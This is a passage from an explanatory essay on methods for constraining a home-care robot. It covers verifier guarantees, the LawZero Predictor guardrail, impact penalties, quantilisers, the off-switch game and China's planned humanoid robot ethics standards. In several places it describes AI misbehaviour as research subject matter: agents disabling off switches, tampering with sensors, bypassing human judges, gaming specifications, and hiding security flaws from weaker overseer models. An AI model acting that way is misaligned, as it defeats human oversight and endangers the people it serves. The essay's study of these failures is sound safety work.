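
If the three theories about the tablets start with equal weights, a verifier with α = 0.01 keeps the heart-tablet theory and refuses, and the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 97 per cent. With α = 0.1, the verifier drops that theory, calculates a risk of 2 per cent and approves, but the minimum probability that the guarantee holds falls to 70 per cent.

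### After the refusal

The robot can often resolve a refusal by finding out more. Suppose it reads the code stamped on a tablet, and the code matches her painkiller. If the chance of a match is 99 per cent when the tablets are hers and 1 per cent when they are her husband's, the weight of the heart-tablet theory falls from 5 per cent to about 0.05 per cent. Both rules now give a bound of 2 per cent (with α = 0.01 for the second), so the verifier approves. The robot could reduce the risk further by asking her when she last took a painkiller.

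However, a limit of 5 per cent per action is much too lax for regular use. If the robot took 25 actions that each carried a 5 per cent risk, the chance of at least one injury would be about 72 per cent. To keep the chance below 1 per cent over a year with 20 such decisions a day, the limit would have to be about 1.4 in a million. The robot could then never bring her a painkiller, because even the right one carries a 0.1 per cent risk in this example.

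### A test with exploding machines

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules in a simulated game. The player chooses among ten actions and learns about their average rewards by playing. The player wants high rewards, but if a reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the game. Reward can therefore conflict with safety, as a company's profits can. Each game lasts up to 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

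The verifier refused almost everything when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions but little reward. As α approached 1, it rarely refused and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, the rule performed much like a check based on the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The rule that picks the largest product was also very cautious, although the data in the game were not independent, as that rule assumes they are.

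The results show that these rules can prevent harm by being cautious, but not that they strike a better balance than a simple average. The game had only 1,024 possible theories, few enough for a computer to consider them all. There would be far more in a household, and Bengio and colleagues list estimating the weights as an open problem.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

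ARIA has since dropped plans to fund specialised AI for the scheme. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he made this decision because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) sets out a revised plan, which moves £18 million from specialised AI to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before.

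The programme's first target is now cybersecurity, where formal proofs have a good record. In an earlier American programme, attackers failed to break verified software components on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware in commercial use are correct.

This is a sensible place to start, since engineers can describe a computer much more precisely than a kitchen. It also means the programme's early results will provide little information about care robots. Ammann mentions robots in human environments only in a list of possible applications.

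### Checks for robots and software agents

The review *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes RoboGuard, a system in which a trusted language model turns safety rules into temporal logic that fits the robot's surroundings. RoboGuard then produces a controller that follows as much of the robot's plan as the rules allow, even if the plan is malicious. Another method translates AI-written robot programs into a form that a computer can check against a specification, and can prove that combinations of verified programs are safe under stated assumptions. But the review finds that checks without a physical trial overstate how well programs work in the real world.

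*Containment Verification* (2026) deals with software agents that act through a fixed set of commands. It proves that no command can break certain rules, whatever the agent's goals. For example, a home-care robot's command for giving medicine could specify the drug, dose and time. Developers could then prove that no command exceeding the daily dose would be carried out.

This works only if every action the robot takes must go through the checked commands. The proof also doesn't cover hardware faults, or deception and manipulation, which depend on the meaning of what the robot says. The robot might be unable to give the woman a second dose but still persuade her to take one herself.

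### LawZero's guardrail

LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, wants to get its estimates of harm from an AI that has no goals of its own. LawZero's scientific director, Yoshua Bengio, led the work on the safety case, which he published with Richardson and colleagues as *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

The proposed AI, called the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so it can learn from what people write without accepting all of it as fact. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers on the world. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) contrasts this with training a system to give answers that users approve of, which can teach it to flatter or deceive them.

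A guardrail would use the Predictor to compare the risk of harm if the system releases an answer with the risk if it withholds the answer. It measures the difference in log-odds:

Δ = logit P(harm if released) − logit P(harm if withheld), where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)).

If Δ reaches a set threshold, the guardrail withholds the answer. Developers could apply the same comparison to a robot's actions. The Predictor's estimate is effectively an average over theories, so the risk from the unidentified tablet would be about 3.6 per cent. If the risk of leaving the woman without a tablet is 1 per cent, Δ is about 1.3, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the action.

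Suppose instead that she is likely to climb out of bed to fetch the tablet herself, so the risk of harm from refusing rises to 5 per cent. Δ is now negative, so the guardrail would let the robot bring her a tablet that it hasn't identified. Calling her nurse would be better, but the comparison doesn't include that option. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious choice. They say that when withholding carries its own risk, the threshold needs separate analysis and the agent needs a safe default action.

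### How likely the Predictor is to be dangerous

The guardrail is useful only if the Predictor itself is trustworthy. The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous one:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by their training score. R is the largest share of any group that is dangerous before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

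These numbers are only an illustration. The paper argues that R is tiny because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. It argues that C is small because nothing in training rewards that coordination. Both arguments are plausible, but the theorem can't establish either number. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the theorem's assumptions.

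The theorem also doesn't cover the mistakes that matter most for the tablet. It concerns harms that take many coordinated errors, and the paper leaves out honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. A Predictor with no hidden goals could still misjudge what is in the dish, and that single error could kill the woman.

LawZero has not finished the design. The paper specifies what the system for sorting claims from facts must do but gives no complete algorithm for it. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes a guardrail for existing models as LawZero's immediate goal. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Predictor with independent checks, which would help if the Predictor's estimate were wrong.

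### Models of the physical world

Like the proofs for safety filters, a certificate is only as reliable as the model behind it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) makes this point about formal methods in general, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that reliable world models "remain challenging to construct". Even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether the tablet is toxic to the woman, because that also depends on facts about her body that someone has to measure.

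Dalrymple and colleagues reply that developers can include the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose ε is 1 in 10,000 and each step lasts a second. The guaranteed probability of staying safe is then about 90 per cent for a task of 1,000 seconds (nearly 17 minutes) and close to zero for a whole day. The robot might still be safe, but the calculation would no longer provide any evidence of it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it must pass the check again or switch to a safe mode.

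They also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a strong reply, because people can examine and correct explicit assumptions. They argue, less convincingly for robots, that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough for people to model accurately. But a robot can drop someone without planning anything, and people may not have an accurate model even if one is possible.

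### Stating harm formally

In their outline for a household robot, Dalrymple and colleagues list "ensuring no harm comes to humans" as part of the specification, but engineers would still need to define that goal. They could use a measurable substitute, such as the number of drug injuries, but that would invite specification gaming, since a robot could prevent every drug injury by never bringing the woman her medicine.

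The translation into formal language can go wrong too. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two language models on 303 reasoning problems and found that a proof can be valid even when the translation is unfaithful. Suppose the rule is that the woman must wait four hours between painkillers. If the formal version counts only the tablets that the robot gave her, the verifier could correctly prove that the robot follows the formal version when it gives her a tablet, even though she took one herself an hour ago.

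Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches also need a formal statement of what the system should do. They suggest using several specifications together and having AI look for cases where two of them conflict. Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the verifier should treat different readings of "harm" as different theories. If one plausible reading counted leaving the woman in pain as harm, the verifier would take that into account when assessing a refusal.

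Bengio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation might by itself solve the alignment problem. They think their own definition can be imperfect because the Predictor isn't trained to bring about or prevent the events the definition covers. This removes one incentive for the Predictor to exploit gaps in the definition. But a planner that needs the guardrail's approval may still search for harmful actions that the definition leaves out.

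### Actions that the model leaves out

A capable planner could also find an action whose effects are missing from the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to include every effect that matters to the specification, overestimating the possibilities if necessary. In a home, nobody can be sure that the model meets this requirement. Bayesian methods have the same problem, because a theory with a starting weight of zero stays at zero whatever the robot observes. If none of the theories allows for something else in the dish having contaminated the tablets, the calculated risk will not include that possibility.

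The planner might even interfere with the evidence. Suppose the robot learns about harm from a fall sensor. As long as the sensor works, "she fell" and "the sensor recorded a fall" fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, the second of Bengio and colleagues' rules is very likely to keep both theories. If tampering with the sensor counts as harmful under the theory about real falls, the verifier can block the robot from switching it off. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop a planner from learning to exploit errors in the verifier's estimates.

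Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching the system as it runs for signs that the world model is wrong. If the woman unexpectedly became drowsy after taking a tablet, a monitor could stop the planner and hand control to a simpler backup system. Ammann describes a similar combination of main controller, monitor and backup, with one certificate covering all three. The backup could stop giving her tablets and call her nurse, but the monitor would react only after she had swallowed the first one.

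## Limits that do not list forbidden acts

A system can get around a list of bans by choosing the closest alternative the list doesn't forbid, so researchers have looked for limits that don't depend on naming forbidden acts. A robot could avoid changing its surroundings more than its task requires, do only the kinds of things people ordinarily do, or let a person decide when it is unsure what that person wants.

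### Side effects

A person carrying a box across a room steps around a vase without being told to. A robot whose reward depends only on speed will knock over the vase if the vase is on the shortest path. AI researchers call this kind of damage a side effect. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a way to discourage side effects without listing them.

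A strict rule against irreversible changes would save the vase, but it would also stop the robot from making an omelette, since nobody can unbreak an egg. Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward r:

r − β × d(s; s′).

Here s is the state the robot has brought about, s′ is a baseline state, d measures the difference between them, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The reward for making an omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, but the reward for saving a second is too small to outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

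Their measure of difference is relative reachability, the average loss in the robot's ability to reach other states:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum covers all N possible states x. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the robot can get from s to x and 0 if it can't.

Suppose the woman's living room has two vases, a lamp and a curtain. Each vase is whole or broken, the lamp is on or off, and the curtain is open or closed, which makes 16 possible states. Opening the curtain incurs no penalty, because the robot can close it again. Breaking one vase makes eight states unreachable, so d is 0.5. Breaking both makes 12 unreachable, so d is 0.75. An older measure depended only on whether the robot could return to the baseline. It gave the maximum penalty for breaking the first vase, so the robot had no reason to avoid breaking the second.

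### The choice of baseline

The obvious baseline is the robot's starting state, but the world also changes without the robot doing anything. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the robot can no longer reach any state in which the dish is full. With the starting state as the baseline, the relative reachability penalty counted this loss against the robot, so the robot took the dish off the belt. A home-care robot with this baseline might take away the woman's breakfast before she could eat it.

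Developers could instead compare the present with what would have happened if the robot had never acted. This solves the problem with the sushi but creates another. In a second simulation, the robot earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the robot was penalized for as long as the vase stayed whole. After earning the reward, it therefore put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior offsetting.

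Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, make a new comparison between acting and doing nothing at every step. The robot is penalized once for moving the vase to safety, and the rescued vase then becomes part of the next baseline. This comparison can miss delayed effects, since a vase the robot has just put on a moving belt is still whole a moment later. The robot therefore has to predict the effects of each option over a longer period.

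### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals, which the robot doesn't pursue but must remain able to achieve. Let Q_i(s, a) be how well the robot could achieve goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as it could. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives each action the score

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no action)| / Σ Q_i(s, no action).

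R is the reward for the task, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for changing things. The second sum keeps the penalty in proportion to what the robot can achieve anyway.

Suppose the robot is fetching the woman's glasses. It can go round a small table or push past it and knock over a vase of flowers. These are illustrative values:

| | No action | Go round | Push past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to keep the flowers fresh | 10 | 10 | 2 |
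| Ability to keep the floor dry | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Ability to reach the kitchen quickly | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Sum of changes | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| Reward for the task | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Score with λ = 6 | 0 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The robot goes around the vase, even though it has no goal about breaking vases. Turner and colleagues found that even random auxiliary goals work in simple settings, because a drastic act tends to affect many goals at once.

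The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, which matters when someone is about to switch the robot off. If the robot does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve any of its auxiliary goals. Hiding from its owner would make it better able to achieve all of them, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also hinder changes people want.

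### Results in simple simulations

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small grids, where a simulated agent could move one square at a time or stay put. They compared AUP with an agent that had no penalty and with the original form of relative reachability.

| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed |
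| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling the off switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase and then putting it back | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The AUP agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its grid and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model disabled the off switch unless λ was above 1. With λ above 1, it never went to the goal square in the grids that had one.

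The baseline seems to matter more than the choice between states and goals. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their step-by-step baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. In a later version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues found that both measures did well with that baseline on the three tasks where they tried it.

Neither result shows that the methods would work in a home. Computing relative reachability exactly means comparing every pair of states, and a room with only 40 objects, each in one of two positions, has about a trillion states. AUP needs only an estimate for each auxiliary goal, but the estimates have to be accurate enough to reflect a spill or a fall.

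### When doing nothing does harm

These penalties use inaction as the safe baseline, but inaction is sometimes dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving along a winding road. If the AI did nothing, the car would crash, so spilling coffee in the car is no worse than the baseline and incurs no penalty. The same problem arises when the home-care robot is halfway through lifting the woman. If "no action" means that its arms go limp, almost any clumsy way of putting her down compares well with dropping her. Lowering her gently onto the bed would be a better baseline, but someone would have to choose a suitable default for every task.

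AUP also does not penalize the robot for standing by. If the woman is choking, the robot would be penalized for calling an ambulance, which will bring strangers into the house and change a great deal, but not for watching her choke. Developers can put a high value on saving her life in the main reward, but they must then foresee the emergencies in which the robot should act.

AUP also measures what the robot can do, so it accounts for the woman's freedom only indirectly. If the nephew persuaded the robot to turn her friends away, she would lose much of her social life. But the penalty might be close to zero, because the robot could still clean, cook and fetch as well as before.

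### A later test with language models

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's penalty to AI agents built on language models. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several weaker AI models that act as overseers. The method penalizes an action if the overseers score it differently from a cautious default action.

They also let λ change with experience. After each action, the system sets

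λ_new = λ + η × (loss − α),

where the loss is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, α is the rate of harm that people will accept, and η controls the speed of adjustment. With α at 5 per cent and η at 0.1, one harmful action raises λ by 0.095, and each harmless one lowers it by 0.005. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to cancel the extra caution from one harmful action. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed α, provided that the default is harmless, the overseers can tell every other action from it, and the system finds out about each loss.

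In one experiment, a coding agent offered three solutions to each of 300 software problems. About half the time, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough solution. Ten overseers, each a smaller model that saw only four other files from the project, scored the code.

| Way of choosing | Flawed code accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal solution | 0% | 12.0% |
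| AUP-style penalty, α = 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| AUP-style penalty, α = 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system kept close to its targets, but the overseers did little to increase the number of problems solved. Someone who ignored the overseers and chose the thorough solution at random one time in 11, and the minimal one otherwise, could expect to accept flawed code 5 per cent of the time and solve about 13.5 per cent of the problems. This result differs from that of the AUP-style penalty by two or three problems out of 300.

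The method did better in a text adventure with moral choices. With α at 15 per cent, the rate of avoidable ethical violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent, and the agent's average reward stayed about the same (54.0 without the penalty and 55.5 with it). Randomly mixing the cautious and unrestricted agents to get the same violation rate would have given an average reward of only about 46.

Overman and Bayati warn that their method is poorly suited to preventing very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average and becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong. It could teach the home-care robot to break fewer cups, but it would be a dangerous way for the robot to learn which tablets are lethal.

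### Choosing among ordinary acts

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit called the quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, such as the acts a human carer might perform in a given situation and how often they might perform each one. It ranks these acts by how well they serve the goal, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of them at random.

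Let D(a) be the probability of act a in the base distribution. Among the acts that the quantiliser keeps, the relative frequencies stay the same, but the probabilities have to add up to 1 again. Each kept act therefore has probability D(a)/q, apart from any act on the borderline, which may have less. Every other act has probability zero. If Q(a) is the quantiliser's probability of choosing a, then

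Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm from each act, which nobody has to know and which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all acts gives

expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution.

If q is 0.01 and carers do something terrible once in a million decisions, the quantiliser does it at most once in ten thousand. A robot that always took the highest-scoring act would do the terrible thing whenever it scored highest. The bound doesn't depend on how clever the robot is or how many plans it can think of, so it should hold even when the robot is more capable than people, as long as it can choose only from the base distribution.

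In a simple version, the robot draws 100 acts from the base distribution and carries out the best one. It can choose a harmful act only if that act is among the 100, so the probability of choosing that act is at most 100 × D(a), the same bound as for q = 0.01.

Taylor's method also avoids a problem with "satisficing", or accepting any plan that is good enough. A satisficer might build another machine that maximises, because that could be the easiest way to get a good enough result. Carers almost never build such machines, so a quantiliser based on carers would almost never do so either.

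### Where the safe acts come from

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on theoretical problems with AI agents, compares quantilising to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected the apples. But the paper also raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from.

Human carers are an imperfect source. Suppose they rush one lift in 50, and rushed lifts score highest because they save time. With q at 0.01, the quantiliser could keep only rushed lifts, so the robot might rush every time. The bound does not protect against a bad habit with a base rate of q or more. *When to use quantilization* states the assumption that a teacher may forget to mention some failures, but not the mistakes the teacher often makes. Copying carers also assumes that what is safe for a person is safe for a robot,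 which may not be true of a grip or a quick turn.

Small risks add up over many decisions. At 20 decisions a day, a one in 10,000 risk of disaster per decision gives about a 52 per cent chance of at least one disaster in a year. The problem is worse when harm takes several unusual steps. If carers take each of three independent steps once in 1,000 tries, they will take all three once in a billion tries. A quantiliser with q at 0.01 can take each step up to once in ten tries, and so all three up to once in 1,000. MIRI acknowledges in its summary that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

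Developers could have the robot choose whole days of actions instead of single acts, which would bring the factor back to 1/q per day, but they would then need a reliable distribution of entire days of care. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the mathematics to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm showing that the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

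### The cost in performance

The bound limits good acts as well as bad ones. If one carer in a million would notice an early sign of a stroke, a quantiliser with q at 0.01 will act on it at most one time in ten thousand, even if the robot recognises the sign every time. An act that no carer would take has a probability of zero. Lowering q lets the robot use more of its ability but weakens the guarantee at the same rate.

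*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed goals. A car had to reach a finish line but earned points for being further to the right. A one-legged hopper had to move forward but earned points for leaning forward. A pinball player could score points repeatedly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw each time, so the car stayed on a hill and the hopper fell over.

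The quantilisers, which learned from people's attempts at the three tasks, did better than the optimisers on all of them. But plain imitation of all the attempts did somewhat better than quantilising in the car and pinball tasks. A quantiliser clearly beat imitation only in the hopper task, with q set to 0.01. The abstract's claim that quantilisation outperformed the baselines on these tasks therefore overstates the results.

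Carey's theory also limits when quantilising is the best choice. Quantilising gives the strongest guarantee when the stated goal may overlook harm but can't overlook unlimited benefits. Only the pinball task met this condition, yet the hopper task showed the largest gain. The theory was a poor guide to these results, perhaps because the quantilisers had only samples of human play and copied them imperfectly.

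*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that optimising less strongly restricts all of an agent's planning, and would probably reduce performance too much to justify the safety gained. The paper is more positive about limiting how far ahead an agent optimises, citing a test in which this prevented language-model agents from exploiting their rewards over several steps. In a discussion in Forethought's newsletter, a commenter calls quantilisers a "cool" idea but says that how to train one is an open problem.

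### The off-switch game

A robot could also leave difficult decisions to a person, if it has a reason to accept the answer. The ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark tests whether a planner asks for help when it is unsure, but a robot might ask and then ignore the reply. A robot that is certain of its goal has a motive to ignore a reply telling it to shut down, because it can't achieve the goal if it is turned off.

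*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot whose goal is whatever the person wants, but which isn't sure what that is. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the home-care robot wants to move the woman's heart medicine to the evening because of a pattern in months of readings. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that this will prevent a hospital stay, worth +10, and a 40 per cent chance that it will cause one, worth −30. Doing nothing is worth 0. Acting without asking is worth

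0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6.

A doctor who always judges correctly would allow the change when it would help and stop it when it would harm. Deferring to her is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, the best of the three options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfect judge, and that it strictly gains if it is unsure whether the act is good or bad. If the doctor switches the robot off, the robot learns something about what the woman needs.

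Now suppose the doctor gets it wrong with probability e, whichever case she faces. She allows a helpful change with probability 1 − e and a harmful one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 30 = 6 − 18e.

Deferring to the doctor is better than doing nothing only if her error rate, e, is below one third. If she can only guess, she is wrong half the time, and deferring to her is worth −3. The robot should then leave the medicine alone, which is cautious but loses the benefit of the pattern it found.

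### When people can no longer judge

The robot's alternative to asking depends on how confident it is that the new time will help. The table varies that confidence and keeps the stakes the same.

| Robot's confidence | Best option without asking | Expected value | Deferring is better while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Do nothing | 0 | 33% |
| 90% | Act | 6 | 25% |
| 99% | Act | 9.6 | 2.9% |

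Once the robot is 99 per cent confident of success, a doctor who makes one mistake in 20 is no longer worth asking, and the robot has an incentive to bypass her. If its confidence is justified, the woman is better off on average, but if the true chance of success is still 60 per cent, she loses 6. The doctor can't tell which is true because she can't interpret the readings on which the robot bases its confidence.

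Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the act's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction).

Δ is the advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option. E[π′] is the average rate at which the person's probability of approving an act rises with the act's true value, and P(correction) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If approval doesn't depend on the true value, the first term is zero and deferring can't help, because the person's decision gives the robot no information about that value.

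Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child can't judge its driving. A more capable robot could come to regard adults in much the same way.

Developers could require the doctor's approval and enforce it with a lock the robot can't open. That would keep her in charge whatever the robot's incentives, but it wouldn't improve her judgement. If she guessed, the expected value would still be −3, so she would do better to refuse any change she couldn't assess.

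### Objections to the game

The model gives the person an unusual advantage. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), chance determines the value of the act, and only the person knows this value. With the heart medicine, the doctor may know less than the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for human error, but assume that it becomes rarer as the stakes rise. But people may find a very capable robot's most consequential plans the hardest to judge.

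The person is also the robot's only source of information in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, gather information from them, and then decide whether to act. The home-care robot has other sources, including medical records, sensors and perhaps the internet.

Making the robot permanently unsure wouldn't solve this. A robot with no idea what people want can't choose useful acts to propose, and in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of acts available. They recommend that the robot's uncertainty match the evidence. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty alone doesn't ensure that it will defer.

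Turner and colleagues summarise a further criticism, made by Ryan Carey in 2018, that the approach behind the game relies on a correct description of the values people might have. Suppose the robot considers many theories of what the woman wants, but all of them rank health above privacy. When she refuses a medical scan to protect her privacy, the robot can only explain her refusal as a mistake. Turner and colleagues reply with AUP, which uses no theory of human values but still encouraged their simulated agent to accept being switched off. They tested this only on one small grid, with an agent that had a perfect model of it.

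### What designers have to supply

None of the three methods needs a list of forbidden acts, but each needs something else that may be hard to provide.

| Method | What designers must supply | What they can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Impact penalty | A harmless default, goals or states to preserve, and a price for changing them | Which acts cause damage |
| Quantiliser | A base distribution that is safe enough, and a fraction q | What the stated goal leaves out |
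| Deference | A range of possible values that includes the person's own, and a person who can judge the act | Which of those values the person holds |

The heart medicine is a hard case for all of these limits. Unless the robot's model predicted the hospital stay, an impact penalty might barely penalise the new time, because the robot could still do its other tasks just as well. Deference fails if the doctor can't assess the pattern. A quantiliser based on careful human carers would almost certainly leave the medicine alone, because such carers don't change a prescription because of a pattern that no doctor has seen. It would do the same even if the robot was right and the change would have kept her out of hospital.

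## Who sets the range and how it is revised

Kamishima, Gremmen and Akizawa left open who should decide what a robot may do. For the home-care robot, the candidates are the company that builds it, the woman who uses it, the bodies that write technical standards, and the state.

| | What they know | Whom they answer to | What they can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | How the robot works and how it did in tests | Owners and customers, and courts after an accident | Most limits in the software, often within days |
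| Users | What they want and what happens at home | Mostly themselves | Their own refusals, if the robot obeys them |
| Standards bodies | What has gone wrong in many companies' products | Their members, who often include manufacturers | Nothing directly, unless a law or a buyer demands the standard |
| States | Accidents across the country, if people report them | Courts, and voters in a democracy | Bans, fines and recalls |

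Developers know the most about their systems and can act fastest. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra based on its own tests. But a developer can loosen a limit as quickly as it can tighten one, perhaps because a competitor has loosened its own.

The woman knows better than any company whether she minds the robot washing her. But she may not notice that it has slowly changed her habits, and she can't consent for the friend its cameras record. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, a comparison of rules on AI companions, Xin (2026) finds that American law largely lets users decide how close they become to a companion and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while Chinese regulators treat users as vulnerable and want developers to build values into the design. The American approach respects a woman who enjoys talking to her robot about her late husband, but it protects her less well if the company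 earns more the longer she talks.

All four could share the decision. If each may remove actions from the range but not restore what another has removed, the range is

P(s) = P_state(s) ∩ P_standard(s) ∩ P_developer(s) ∩ P_user(s).

The woman could then forbid the robot to enter her bedroom, and the company couldn't overrule her refusal to be lifted. Any one of the four parties could tighten a limit, but all four would have to agree to loosen it. This rule is sensible when the robot can safely refuse to act. It works badly when the limits together leave the robot no safe action, so someone would also have to check the combined range.

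### China's plan for humanoid robots

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a plan for nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including one on ethical design. The other eight cover areas such as electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, cryptography and data recording, as Stan (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot ethics standard*. The ethics standard is aimed at robots that work close to people, including in home care.

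Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, list what China's planned standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots would contain. A robot would have to identify itself as a robot for as long as it was switched on. It would have to get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact and have a one-touch control to turn off its emotional mode. It would have to limit "excessive emotional companionship" and could not lead users into emotional dependence. The standard would also cover consent to data collection, encryption of biometric data, and permanent erasure of data when an owner scraps the robot. Each robot would carry an identifier that nobody could alter, so that investigators could trace an incident to whoever was responsible.

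China's mandatory ethics standards for humanoid robots are not yet in force. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) invited comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to start drafting them, and each project has 18 months to produce a draft, according to N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026). *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that China's rules on human-like AI services, which five government departments issued on 10 April 2026, took effect on 15 July. Binding rules can change products quickly. Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed intimate role-play from some chatbots after China barred minors from virtual romances.

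The main drafters of the ethics standard include the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, alongside a state standards institute and Peking University. Manufacturers, who know what a factory can build and what it costs, often help write Chinese safety standards. For example, MIIT's *2025 年第三批强制性国家标准制修订计划* (2025) lists several cable makers among the drafters of a standard for cables.

The conflict of interest is greater here than with cables. In June 2026, UBTech unveiled lifelike companions with silicone skin and more than 20 emotional expressions and states. Premium versions cost about $137,000. The company will help decide how much emotional companionship is excessive. None of the drafters that N1 names represents people who receive care. These people could comment, as anyone could, but they had only seven days. In August, MIIT allowed 30 days for comments on a broader guideline that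 proposes at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

### What an inspector could test

Five industry organisations wrote Shanghai's 2024 guidelines for humanoid robots, which asked makers to "effectively safeguard human dignity" (OODA Loop, *China's Laws of Robotics*, 2024). An inspector can't test a robot for dignity, but several items in the new plan are much more concrete.

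| Item | A possible test | What the drafters still have to define |
|---|---|---|
| Constant identification | Run the robot for a day and look for gaps in the signal | What kind of signal is enough |
| Confirmation before intimate contact | Compare the robot's log with a recording of the room | Which contact is intimate, and what counts as a yes |
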